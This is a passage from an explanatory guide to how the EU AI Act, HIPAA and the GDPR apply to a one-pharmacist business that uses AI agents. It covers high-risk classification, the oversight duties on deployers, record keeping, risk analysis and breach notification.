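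The Act has no general exemption for small firms. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers every firm in the EU that uses AI in its work, and foreign firms if their AI's output is used in the EU. It does not cover an American pharmacy that serves only local patients, so suppose the owner's pharmacy is in an EU country and has sales of €1.5 million a year. Her duties depend on whether she is a provider or a deployer, and on whether each agent's use counts as high-risk.

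### Provider or deployer

A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. If the owner subscribes to an ordering agent, the software company is the provider and she is the deployer.

She can become a provider without selling anything, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If she pays a freelancer to build an agent that answers patients' messages in the pharmacy's name, or builds it herself with a coding agent, she is probably its provider. Typing opening hours into a product she has bought is plainly use, but connecting a language model to her patient records and writing ten pages of instructions for it looks more like development. The definitions don't settle where use ends and development begins.

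Whether a small firm counts as a provider matters a great deal if its agent is a high-risk system. For most agents it makes little difference, because a provider's main extra duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

### How a new instruction can make her a provider

Under Article 25, a firm takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on, or substantially modifies, a high-risk system already on the market. The same applies if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

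A small firm could easily change a system's purpose by accident. Suppose the owner uses an AI assistant sold for writing letters and managing calendars, whose terms clearly exclude recruitment, and she asks it to pick the best ten of 80 job applications. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so on a straightforward reading of Article 25 she is now the provider of a high-risk system.

She would then have to do more work than any pharmacist would take on to fill one vacancy. She would have to set up a risk management process and a quality management system, write technical documentation, test the AI system's accuracy, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, register it in an EU database and keep monitoring it.

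The sentence in the software company's terms that makes the owner a provider can also free the company from having to help her. Normally the original provider must give the new one its documentation, explain the known ways the system fails and allow technical access. But the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removes this duty if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

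If the company had advertised the assistant for hiring, the owner would have remained a deployer. She might also remain one if the company had advertised it for practically everything. The Commission's draft treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements promote them. Because the owner's legal position can depend on the company's marketing, she should read what the company says the product is for, and save a copy, before she gives an agent a new kind of job.

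### Which of the pharmacy's agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it belongs to a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The product rule covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

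| Agent | Probable class | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier orders | Not high-risk | Very little, since Annex III has no category for buying stock |
| Insurance claims | Not high-risk | Deciding on a public authority's behalf who is entitled to a benefit |
| Refill requests | Not high-risk while it checks dates and quantities | Recommending doses or judging whether medicines are safe together |
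| Patient messages | Not high-risk for opening hours and collection times | Advising on treatment or sorting emergencies by urgency |
| Job applications | High-risk | Already high-risk if it ranks or filters applicants |

The claims agent falls outside Annex III's health insurance category, which is aimed at insurers' use of AI to assess risk and set prices. The agent fills in claim forms for medicines patients have already received and doesn't set anyone's premium.

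The refill and message agents are harder to classify. Software that only stores or passes on information generally isn't a medical device, so an agent can probably repeat the dose printed on a patient's label without being one. An agent that works out a new dose from a patient's kidney function is much closer to giving treatment advice. If it is a medical device, it would generally need an outside assessment because it informs treatment decisions, and that would make it high-risk. The message agent could also be high-risk, because Annex III lists systems for emergency patient triage. A company should get legal advice before selling an agent for moving messages about chest pain to the top of the owner's inbox.

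This classification is a poor guide to danger in a pharmacy. A refill agent that copies the wrong drug strength from a record could kill someone, yet it may fall outside the high-risk rules because it only moves information around. The owner shouldn't conclude from the table that this agent needs less attention than the one that reads job applications.

The answers in the table are also provisional. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments in late November, does not mention one.

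### An agent that screens job applicants

Recruitment is the high-risk use a very small firm is most likely to encounter. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. If an owner uses an agent to rank 80 applications for an assistant's job, the system is high-risk, regardless of the firm's size or the job's hours.

Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final decision. This makes sense given how people treat machine suggestions. For example, an owner who reads only the agent's top ten applicants has let the agent reject the other 70.

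Article 6(3) makes exceptions for listed systems that don't pose a significant risk. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. An agent that converts 80 CVs to the same layout probably qualifies. An agent that revises the owner's shortlist doesn't qualify if it suggests a substantially different one, because an improvement has to stay close to the original result, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. A listed system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically, never qualifies, and it is hard to rank applicants by suitability without profiling them.

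The list of high-risk uses also includes managing existing staff. Using an agent to assign shifts according to how fast each employee works would probably be high-risk, but using it to assign them based only on who is available would not be.

### What applies now and what comes later

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but left most of the others in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) give these dates:

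| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on AI literacy | Applies now, with a weaker literacy duty since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules | The message agent has to identify itself as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None in ordinary use |
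| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III | The agent that ranks job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | A dosing agent that counts as a medical device |

Most of the bans listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, such as those on social scoring and scraping faces from the internet, have little to do with a pharmacy. But a careless owner could break two others. One covers emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so she can't use a telephone tool that scores her assistants' moods from their voices. The other covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A message agent that pressured confused elderly patients into buying unsuitable remedies could break it.

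Since July 2026, Article 4 has required firms only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. The original version required firms to ensure, as far as they could, that these people had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now firms don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The pharmacy's owner should therefore show her assistants and any relief pharmacist how the agents work and where they go wrong. Although the owner's own understanding matters most, if she works alone she may have nobody to train under this wording.

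Article 50's transparency rules require the provider of the message agent to design it so that patients know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If the owner bought the agent, the software company is responsible for this notice, but she should check that it appears. If she had the agent built, she is probably responsible. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists separate duties for deployers, covering deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published texts. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency rules on 20 July 2026, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026).

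Under Article 50, one person can also do the review. If an agent writes an article about flu vaccination for the pharmacy's website, the owner may have to disclose that AI wrote it, because it informs the public on a matter of public interest. She doesn't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and she can do both of these herself.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act doesn't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An owner who starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the high-risk duties for a while. Relying on this for long is risky, because suppliers update agents often and nobody has yet settled which updates count as a significant change.

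### What Article 26 requires of a sole overseer

From 2 December 2027, the owner's duties as deployer of the recruitment agent will come mainly from Article 26, which has no lighter version for small firms. The 2026 Regulation didn't amend the article, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives its full text.

She must first follow the provider's instructions for use, which can contain requirements that the Act doesn't impose. Suppose they require a person to read every rejected application. At three minutes each, the 70 rejections would take her three and a half hours, compared with four hours to read all 80 applications without the agent. If the instructions called for two independent reviewers, she couldn't follow them alone. She should read the instructions before she pays for the agent.

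Article 26 also requires the owner to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". She has more authority than most overseers. An employee in a large firm may hesitate to overrule a system that the head of personnel chose, but the owner can ignore the agent's ranking or switch the agent off without asking anyone.

It is less certain that she has the competence and training. She knows what makes a good pharmacy assistant, but she may not know how a ranking system can disadvantage people with foreign qualifications or employment gaps. She can learn much of this from a course and from trying the agent on old applications. Support is the hardest of the four for her to get. The article doesn't define it, but it presumably includes enough time and someone to turn to when a result looks odd, and an owner who supervises the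 agent between customers may have neither.

### Monitoring, suspension and reporting

The owner also has to monitor how the agent performs. She will notice a crash or an absurd ranking, but she will struggle to notice discrimination because she sees so few decisions. Suppose 40 women and 40 men of equal merit apply and the agent picks ten people. An unbiased agent would pick three or fewer women about 16 percent of the time. If she sees three women on the list, she can't tell whether the cause is bias or chance, and she may not hire again for two years. The provider can combine results from hundreds of employers, so she should tell it about anything suspicious, even without proof.

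If she has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when she uses it as instructed, she must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, she must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so an agent that systematically rejected women could cause one.

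Both duties depend on somebody being there to notice a problem. If the owner is ill for a week while the agent keeps rejecting applicants, nobody can suspend it. The simplest remedy is to set the agent to stop unless she confirms each morning that she is at work. She could also show an assistant how to switch it off, which takes far less knowledge than judging its results.

The duty to report is also awkward for the owner because she has to decide whether to report a problem that she may have caused and that nobody else in the firm knows about. In a larger firm, a compliance officer might decide whether somebody else's mistake was serious enough to report. The owner can make her decision a little easier by writing down in advance what would lead her to report, such as any sign that the agent treats applicants differently because of age, sex or origin.

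### The evidence she should keep

Article 26 sets a retention period only for the logs that the agent generates automatically. The owner must keep any of these logs that are under her control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so she must keep a log from 3 March until at least 3 September. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may limit how long she can keep personal data. Many of the logs will be on the software company's servers, where she may not control them. If the company deletes them after 30 days, she may not have broken the rule, but she won't be able to show what the agent did. She should therefore ask for a way to export the logs before she signs the contract.

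The Act doesn't prescribe a record for each of her other duties, but without one she would find it hard to prove she had met them.

| Duty | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | A dated copy of the instructions and of the settings she chose |
| Assign a competent and trained overseer | Course records and notes from trying the agent on old applications |
| Use relevant input data | The job description and the criteria she gave the agent |
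| Monitor the agent | Dated notes on what she checked and when she overruled it |
| Suspend and report | The time she stopped it and copies of what she sent to the provider and the authority |
| Inform people | The notice to applicants and the date they received it |

The owner must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to decide about them. If she used such a system on her existing staff, she would also have to tell them, and any representatives they have, before it started. Article 86 lets a rejected applicant ask her to explain what part the AI played in the decision. She can give a better explanation than "The agent gave you a low score" only if she looked at the application herself and wrote down why she agreed.

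Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A pharmacy that dispenses medicines for a public health service might count as providing a public service. If it does, the owner would have to describe how she uses the recruitment agent, whom it affects, what could go wrong, who oversees it and what she will do if harm occurs. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from 16 November 2026, presents a draft questionnaire for the assessment and a draft notice about which deployers must do one. The consultation is open until 15 January 2027.

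### Whether one person satisfies the Act

One person can probably provide the oversight that Article 26 requires. The article refers to "natural persons" in the plural, but this seems to be ordinary drafting, not a minimum of two. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

The best evidence for this reading is Article 14(5), which does require two people. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Even if the law allowed a shop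 to use such cameras, an owner working alone could not act on a match to a suspected thief. The Act doesn't require a second person for recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices, which suggests that lawmakers left the requirement out deliberately.

The word "separately" in Article 14(5) also rules out primed checks like those on hospital wards. Two shop assistants who looked at the same screen and agreed with each other would not meet the requirement.

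An owner can comply with Article 26 and still be an unreliable overseer. The Act sets no maximum miss rate and no limit on how many agents one person may supervise. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, and a rule requiring them to be competent, trained and authorised might not have changed that.

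A regulator could read Article 26 more strictly. Providers have to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and "necessary support" could include enough time to do so. On that view, an owner who approves 80 rankings between customers has broken Article 26 whatever certificates she holds. This is the better reading, because support would otherwise mean very little, but it is not settled. The amended Article 96 calls for Commission guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26, and the Commission's May draft on classification left those duties to later guidance. Until that guidance is published, the owner can protect herself by limiting the number of applications to what she can read.

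### Relief for small firms

The Act contains several concessions for small firms, and the 2026 Regulation added more. Nearly all of them help firms that make AI systems.

| Concession | Who benefits | Value to the pharmacy as a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation (Article 11) | Providers | None |
| Quality management in proportion to the firm's size (Article 17) | Providers | None |
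| Simplified version of some quality management elements (Article 63) | Providers | None |
| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new AI under an authority's supervision | Mainly providers | Little |
| Practical examples of how to meet the literacy duty (Article 4) | Both | Some |
| Questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers of any size | Some, if she needs the assessment |
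| Lower ceiling on fines (Article 99) | Both | Considerable |

The amendments widened this relief in Article 63. It used to cover only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and annual sales or assets of no more than €2 million. It now covers all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises. The pharmacy was already small enough under the old rule, but as a deployer it doesn't need a quality management system. Standards also focus on providers. Harmonised standards are official technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's timeline records only one by October 2026, and it covers quality management at firms that provide AI.

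The limit on fines helps the pharmacy. For most breaches, including those of Articles 26 and 50, the ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Lewis Silkin. Large companies face whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower. For a pharmacy with sales of €1.5 million, 3 percent is €45,000, which could still be most of a year's profit. For a banned practice, the ceiling is €35 million or 7 percent, which is €105,000 for the pharmacy. Under the amended Article 99, member states must take a small firm's economic viability into account and may use warnings.

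Some of the relief, such as the shorter documentation form, would help the pharmacist if she accidentally became a provider. But even a simplified quality management system for a recruitment tool is far more than she could run on the side, so she gains more by not becoming a provider.

### Who should bear the cost

Small firms mainly complain that compliance has a high fixed cost. Suppose it takes 20 hours to read the instructions, take a course, write the notices and set up the records. That is 15 minutes per applicant for a pharmacy with 80 applicants a year, and nine seconds per applicant for a supermarket chain with 8,000. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost the user about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That would be 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the pharmacy's sales, for a tool it might use once.

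The EU's lawmakers accepted part of this complaint. In the recitals of the 2026 Regulation, which give the reasons for it, they acknowledge that late standards and unprepared national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. They also cite data indicating that a strict AI literacy duty added to the burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Regulation weakened deployers' literacy duty and gave them 16 more months before the rules on listed high-risk uses apply. During the delay, job applicants have to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

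One argument against exempting small firms is that an applicant whom an agent rejects because of her surname suffers the same loss whether the employer has three staff or 30,000. She may be worse off with the small employer, which has no personnel department to complain to and too few applicants for anyone to notice a pattern. The amendments follow this reasoning for providers. Small providers may manage quality in a simpler way, but Article 17 still requires the degree of rigour and level of protection needed for their systems to comply.

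Both sides have a point, since one is considering the burden on the firm and the other the harm to each person. A tiny firm does less damage in total, which is a reason to inspect it less often and shorten its forms. It is a weak reason to let the firm skip oversight, because a bad ranking by the agent harms an applicant just as much at a small firm as at a large one. The best concession for deployers would probably be to make providers include a one-page version of the Article 26 duties with each high-risk product, filled in as far as possible. That would cut the owner's 20 hours without reducing protection for applicants.

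The pharmacy's owner can also read 80 applications herself in about four hours, and then she needs none of the training, notices or logs. Using an agent to rank applicants is worth the legal work for a firm that hires every week, but rarely for one that hires every two years.

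## What health privacy law asks of a small practice

An owner can avoid most of the AI Act's duties by reading job applications herself. Privacy law is harder to avoid, because it applies as soon as an agent opens a patient's record. The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data.

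The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued several sets of HIPAA rules. The Privacy Rule limits who may see and share patients' information, the Security Rule protects electronic records, and the Breach Notification Rule covers what happens when that protection fails. All three are in Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where a number such as 164.308 refers to a section of Part 164.

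### Who is covered

Section 160.103 covers health plans, clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data between formats) and health care providers that send health information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. The definition has no minimum size, and HHS applied it to Vision Upright MRI, a scanning business with one facility in San Jose. A pharmacy or one-doctor practice that bills insurers electronically is also covered. A therapist who takes only cash and doesn't deal with insurers electronically may not be covered, though state privacy law can still apply.

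The rules protect information that identifies a person and concerns their health, care or payment for care. The pharmacy's refill, claims and message agents all need this information. The ordering agent does not, but it takes its usage rates from the dispensing records, which contain it. If the software gives the ordering agent only weekly totals for each medicine, the owner has one fewer agent to oversee for privacy.

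### Two officials, one owner

Section 164.530(a) requires a firm to have a privacy official, who develops its privacy policies, and section 164.308(a)(2) requires a security official, who develops its security policies. Neither section requires the two officials to be different people, so the owner can hold both posts, and she should record in writing that she does.

This is convenient, but as with her other jobs, nobody else is there to object if, for example, she gives an agent access to every record because that is easier to set up.

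### The risk analysis

The Security Rule requires an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the electronic patient information a firm holds (section 164.308(a)(1) in the government's online text, eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*). The assessment has to cover whether outsiders could see the information, whether someone or something could wrongly change it, and whether it will be available when the pharmacy needs it.

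HHS (2025) advises providers to identify how patient information enters, moves through and leaves their systems. For the message agent, the owner could start by tracing a single text from a patient. The text arrives through a messaging service. The agent looks up the patient and sends the text and part of the record to a language model on another company's servers, which returns a reply. Copies may remain in several logs. At each point, she would ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

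Suppose the agent answers 10,000 messages a year (40 a day for 250 days) and opens the wrong patient's record once in every 2,000. It would make five such mistakes a year, any of which could reveal someone's medicines to a stranger. The owner might then make the agent match a date of birth as well as a name. The same section requires her to act on the risks she finds in her analysis.

She also has to repeat part of this work when her systems change, because Section 164.308(a)(8) requires a new evaluation after changes that affect security. Giving an agent access to patient records is such a change. An analysis from 2023 that covers a till and two computers is not enough for a pharmacy that now has four agents.

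### What the agent may see, and the record it leaves

Under sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d), the pharmacy must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This limit doesn't apply when a provider requests information for treatment, so the owner can ask a doctor for a patient's full history. That exception doesn't clearly extend to an agent searching the pharmacy's own records. To say whether a prescription is ready, the agent needs to see only the prescription's status, not the patient's diagnosis.

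The Security Rule dates from 2003, but its access standard, section 164.312(a), fits agents well. It allows access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights. It also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", which leaves some doubt about whether an agent is one. The owner should give each agent its own login anyway, since otherwise the log won't show whether she or the agent opened a record.

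Section 164.312(b) requires a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain patient information, and section 164.308(a)(1) requires regular reviews of those records. The rule doesn't define "regular", but a weekly review is easier to defend than an annual one for an agent that answers 40 patients a day. The owner should also note the date and result of each review and keep the notes for six years, the period that section 164.316(b) sets for required documentation.

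### The contract with the AI supplier

A company that handles patient information on the pharmacy's behalf is a business associate. Sections 164.308(b) and 164.502(e) require the pharmacy to have a written contract with the company before sharing that information. Under section 164.314(a), the company must agree in the contract to follow the Security Rule, bind its subcontractors to do the same, and report security incidents to the pharmacy.

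The company that sells the message agent probably rents its language model from another company. HIPAA makes the seller, not the practice owner, responsible for the contract with that subcontractor. The owner should still ask who the subcontractor is, because she needs to know that to trace her patients' information in the risk analysis.

The easiest way to break this rule is to paste a patient's message into an ordinary chatbot account that isn't covered by a business associate agreement. HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of past cases, includes a 2017 case headed "No Business Associate Agreement? $31K Mistake". An owner who runs a model entirely on her own computer doesn't need an agreement for it, but she has to secure it herself.

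HHS can also pursue the supplier. In March 2026 it settled with MMG Fusion, a software company that receives patient information from health care providers and communicates directly with their patients, according to Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR’s continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026). The message agent's supplier does nearly the same thing. The company's breach affected 15 million people, far more than any one pharmacy could expose.

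The contract covers how the supplier handles data, but it need not cover the quality of the agent's answers. An agent could send the right patient instructions for a dangerously wrong dose over a secure connection without the supplier breaking any of the data-handling terms.

### When a message goes to the wrong person

If the agent tells one patient that another patient's antidepressant is ready, section 164.402 requires the owner to treat this as a breach unless she can show a low probability that the information was compromised. She has to consider what the message revealed, who received it, whether that person saw it, and how far she has reduced the risk. She may be able to show a low probability if the recipient confirms that he deleted the message unread, but probably not if he replied "Wrong person!", since his reply suggests he read it.

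Section 164.404 requires her to notify the affected patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Section 164.408 requires her to tell HHS as well. If the breach affects fewer than 500 people, she has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to do this. If it affects 500 or more, she must tell HHS when she notifies the patients, and section 164.406 also requires her to notify the media if more than 500 of them live in one state.

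The 60 days can start before the owner knows about the breach, because the law treats a breach as discovered on the first day she would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. If the agent sent the message on 3 March and an ordinary weekly review would have shown it by 10 March, an owner who first opens the log in June may already have missed the deadline.

### How the Security Rule adjusts to size

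Under section 164.306(b), a firm choosing security measures must consider its size, capabilities and costs, as well as the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. The pharmacy must still analyze its risks and review its logs, but because it is small, it can keep the analysis in a spreadsheet and review the logs by hand, whereas a hospital would need specialist software.

The rule also divides its detailed measures into "required" and "addressable" ones. Risk analysis is required, while encryption and automatic logoff are addressable. Under section 164.306(d), the owner must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable for her pharmacy. If it isn't, she must document why and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. For instance, she might reject a two-minute logoff on the dispensing computer because she would have to sign in dozens of times a day, and instead set it to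 ten minutes and place the screen where customers can't see it.

This flexibility suits firms with unusual systems, but it leaves someone with no compliance training to decide what is reasonable. A fixed list would be easier to follow, though it could cost more.

### The Security Rule overhaul is still a proposal

In January 2025, HHS proposed a rule closer to a fixed list of security measures. It would end the distinction between required and addressable measures, mandate multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code from a phone), and expand the encryption requirements. Firms would also need an inventory of their technology and a map of their network, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains.

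None of this is law yet, although some articles describe it as final. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but the federal regulatory agenda now lists it as a long-term action with a date of July 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. That date is a planning estimate, and HHS could miss it. The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals. For now, the existing Security Rule remains in force.

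HHS has not explained the delay. Cost may be one reason, since the proposal drew more than 4,700 public comments, many about expense. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from a trade group for makers of electronic health records, reports that commenters singled out HHS's estimate of two hours for an annual compliance audit as far too low. The group supports many of the security measures but wants the effort required to depend on risk, because some small firms have nobody dedicated to security. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), published on 4 November, still discusses the rule as a proposal.

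Congress could act first. In late February 2026, a Senate committee voted 22 to 1 to advance a bill that would write many of the same requirements into law and fund grants for practices with few resources, according to Physicians Practice's *Small practices face growing cybersecurity burden as federal rules tighten* (2026).

Part of the confusion may come from a different rule that is already final. HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) reports that firms have until 19 July 2027 to comply. The security changes are not yet final, and July 2027 is only a target for finishing them.

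Under the privacy changes, patients will no longer have to sign to acknowledge the pharmacy's privacy notice, but the owner must update the notice, according to *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026) from the pharmacists' association NCPA. She will also have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records. Such a request could easily arrive as a text to the message agent, so the agent should pass it to her the same day.

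### What happens to small practices that skip the analysis

HHS has an enforcement programme devoted to missing and inadequate risk analyses. Its announcements include these settlements:

| Provider | Announced | What happened | People affected | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Neurology, a small New York practice | April 2025 | Ransomware locked all its electronic patient information | 6,800 | $25,000 |
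| Vision Upright MRI, a small California provider | May 2025 | An outsider got into an unsecured image server | 21,778 | $5,000 |
| Top of the World Ranch, an Illinois addiction treatment centre | February 2026 | A phishing attack opened one worker's email account | 1,980 | $103,000 |

Vision Upright MRI had never done a risk analysis and notified patients late. HHS found that the neurology practice's analysis was not accurate and thorough, and HHS (2026) reached the same conclusion about the treatment centre. All three agreed to analyse their risks, write a plan for reducing them and be monitored for two years. For a firm without compliance staff, these obligations could be a heavier burden than a $5,000 payment.

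The payments weren't proportional to the number of patients, at about 23 cents a person for the MRI provider and $52 for the treatment centre. HHS didn't explain in the announcements how it arrived at the amounts. Section 160.408 allows HHS to consider a firm's size and finances when it sets a penalty, so Physicians Practice seems to go too far in describing HHS as unwilling to treat small size as a mitigating factor.

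Physicians Practice also reports that small practices received more than half of HHS's financial penalties in 2022. So they can't expect to escape notice, but the figure doesn't show that HHS singles them out, since a large share of practices are small.

The chance of a settlement in any one year is probably low. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 settlements over poor risk analyses between January and August 2025, followed by a six-month gap. HHS has continued enforcement since then, and Montague's (2026) *Health plan settlement marks OCR’s 20th ransomware enforcement action* reports that a health plan paid $450,000 in the programme's 14th case. Cases can also take years; the neurology practice reported its attack in December 2020 and settled in April 2025.

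Each of the three cases in the table began with a breach, after which HHS asked for the provider's risk analysis. None of the cases was about an AI agent, but a batch of agent messages sent to the wrong people could lead to the same request.

### The same pharmacy under the GDPR

If the pharmacy were in an EU country, the owner would have many similar duties under the GDPR. Article 9 treats health data as a special category and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. One exception covers health care provided by a professional bound by secrecy, or under that professional's responsibility, so the pharmacist doesn't need consent for every refill. Article 28 requires a contract with the agent's supplier, much as HIPAA does.

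Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment is a written account of what the firm will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. Large-scale use of health data always requires one. Under Recital 91, the use of patients' data by an individual doctor or other health professional should not count as large-scale.

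The message agent may still need an assessment. EU data protection authorities list nine warning signs in their guidelines and advise that processing with two of them will usually need one. The agent's processing has at least three, because it uses a new kind of technology to handle sensitive data about potentially vulnerable people. So the owner should do the assessment, and she can reuse much of it if she ever needs a HIPAA risk analysis.

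Article 37 of the GDPR requires a firm to have a data protection officer if its core activities involve large-scale use of health data. A pharmacy with one pharmacist probably doesn't need one, though a busier pharmacy might, and national law can require an officer in more cases. If the pharmacy needs an officer, the owner can't take the job, because Article 38 rules out conflicts of interest and she would be checking her own decisions about patients' data. She would have to appoint someone else, such as an outside contractor. HIPAA, by contrast, allows her to be both the privacy official and the security official.

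### Decisions the agent can't make alone

Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a patient's heart medicine could have such an effect, but a reply about opening hours does not. Such a decision can use health data only if the patient explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, and both cases require safeguards.

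The owner can avoid the restriction if she actually makes the decision herself. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an owner who confirms every refusal the agent drafts may not be making the decisions herself, so approval fatigue could be a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

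The GDPR also sets a much shorter deadline for reporting breaches. Under Article 33, the owner must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If she finds the misdirected message at 5 p.m. on Friday, she has until 5 p.m. on Monday. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires her to tell the patient too.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this deadline from 72 to 96 hours, limiting it to high-risk breaches and revising Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026 came from a separate proposal and did not bring in these changes. The owner should plan for 72 hours until she confirms that an amending regulation is in force.

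Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR does not set a lower maximum fine for small firms. The maximum for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But any fine must be proportionate, so a pharmacy with sales of €1.5 million is very unlikely to face anything near that.

### One message under both laws

Suppose a patient texts one evening to ask for an early refill of her antidepressant because she is going away. The agent checks her record, which shows that the refill isn't due for ten days, and drafts a refusal.

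| Step | HIPAA | GDPR | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the supplier and sign the contract | 164.308(b), 164.502(e) | Article 28 | The owner |
| Assess the risks before the agent starts | 164.308(a)(1) | Article 35 | The owner, perhaps with a paid adviser |
| Decide which records the agent may open | 164.502(b), 164.312(a) | Article 5 | The owner decides and the software enforces it |
| Read the text and find the record | Must stay within the access she set | Must stay within the access she set | The agent |
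| Refuse the early refill | No general ban on automated refusals | Article 22, if the effect is significant | The owner |
| Record what the agent did | 164.312(b) | Articles 5 and 32 | The software |
| Review that record | 164.308(a)(1) | Articles 24 and 32 | The owner |
| Respond if the reply reaches the wrong person | 164.404, 164.408 | Articles 33 and 34 | The owner |

Neither law requires the owner to do every step herself. A consultant could draft the risk analysis or the breach letter, but she remains responsible for the work. In the United States, she has to make the refusal herself if pharmacy law reserves it for a pharmacist.

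Most of her work comes before the agent answers its first patient, and she can do it in a quiet week. In case a breach happens while she is ill or on holiday, she can leave a relief pharmacist the authority's contact details and a draft notice. The GDPR allows the first notice to be incomplete, so whoever is there on the Monday can report the misdirected message and send the remaining details later.

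## What pharmacy law leaves to the pharmacist

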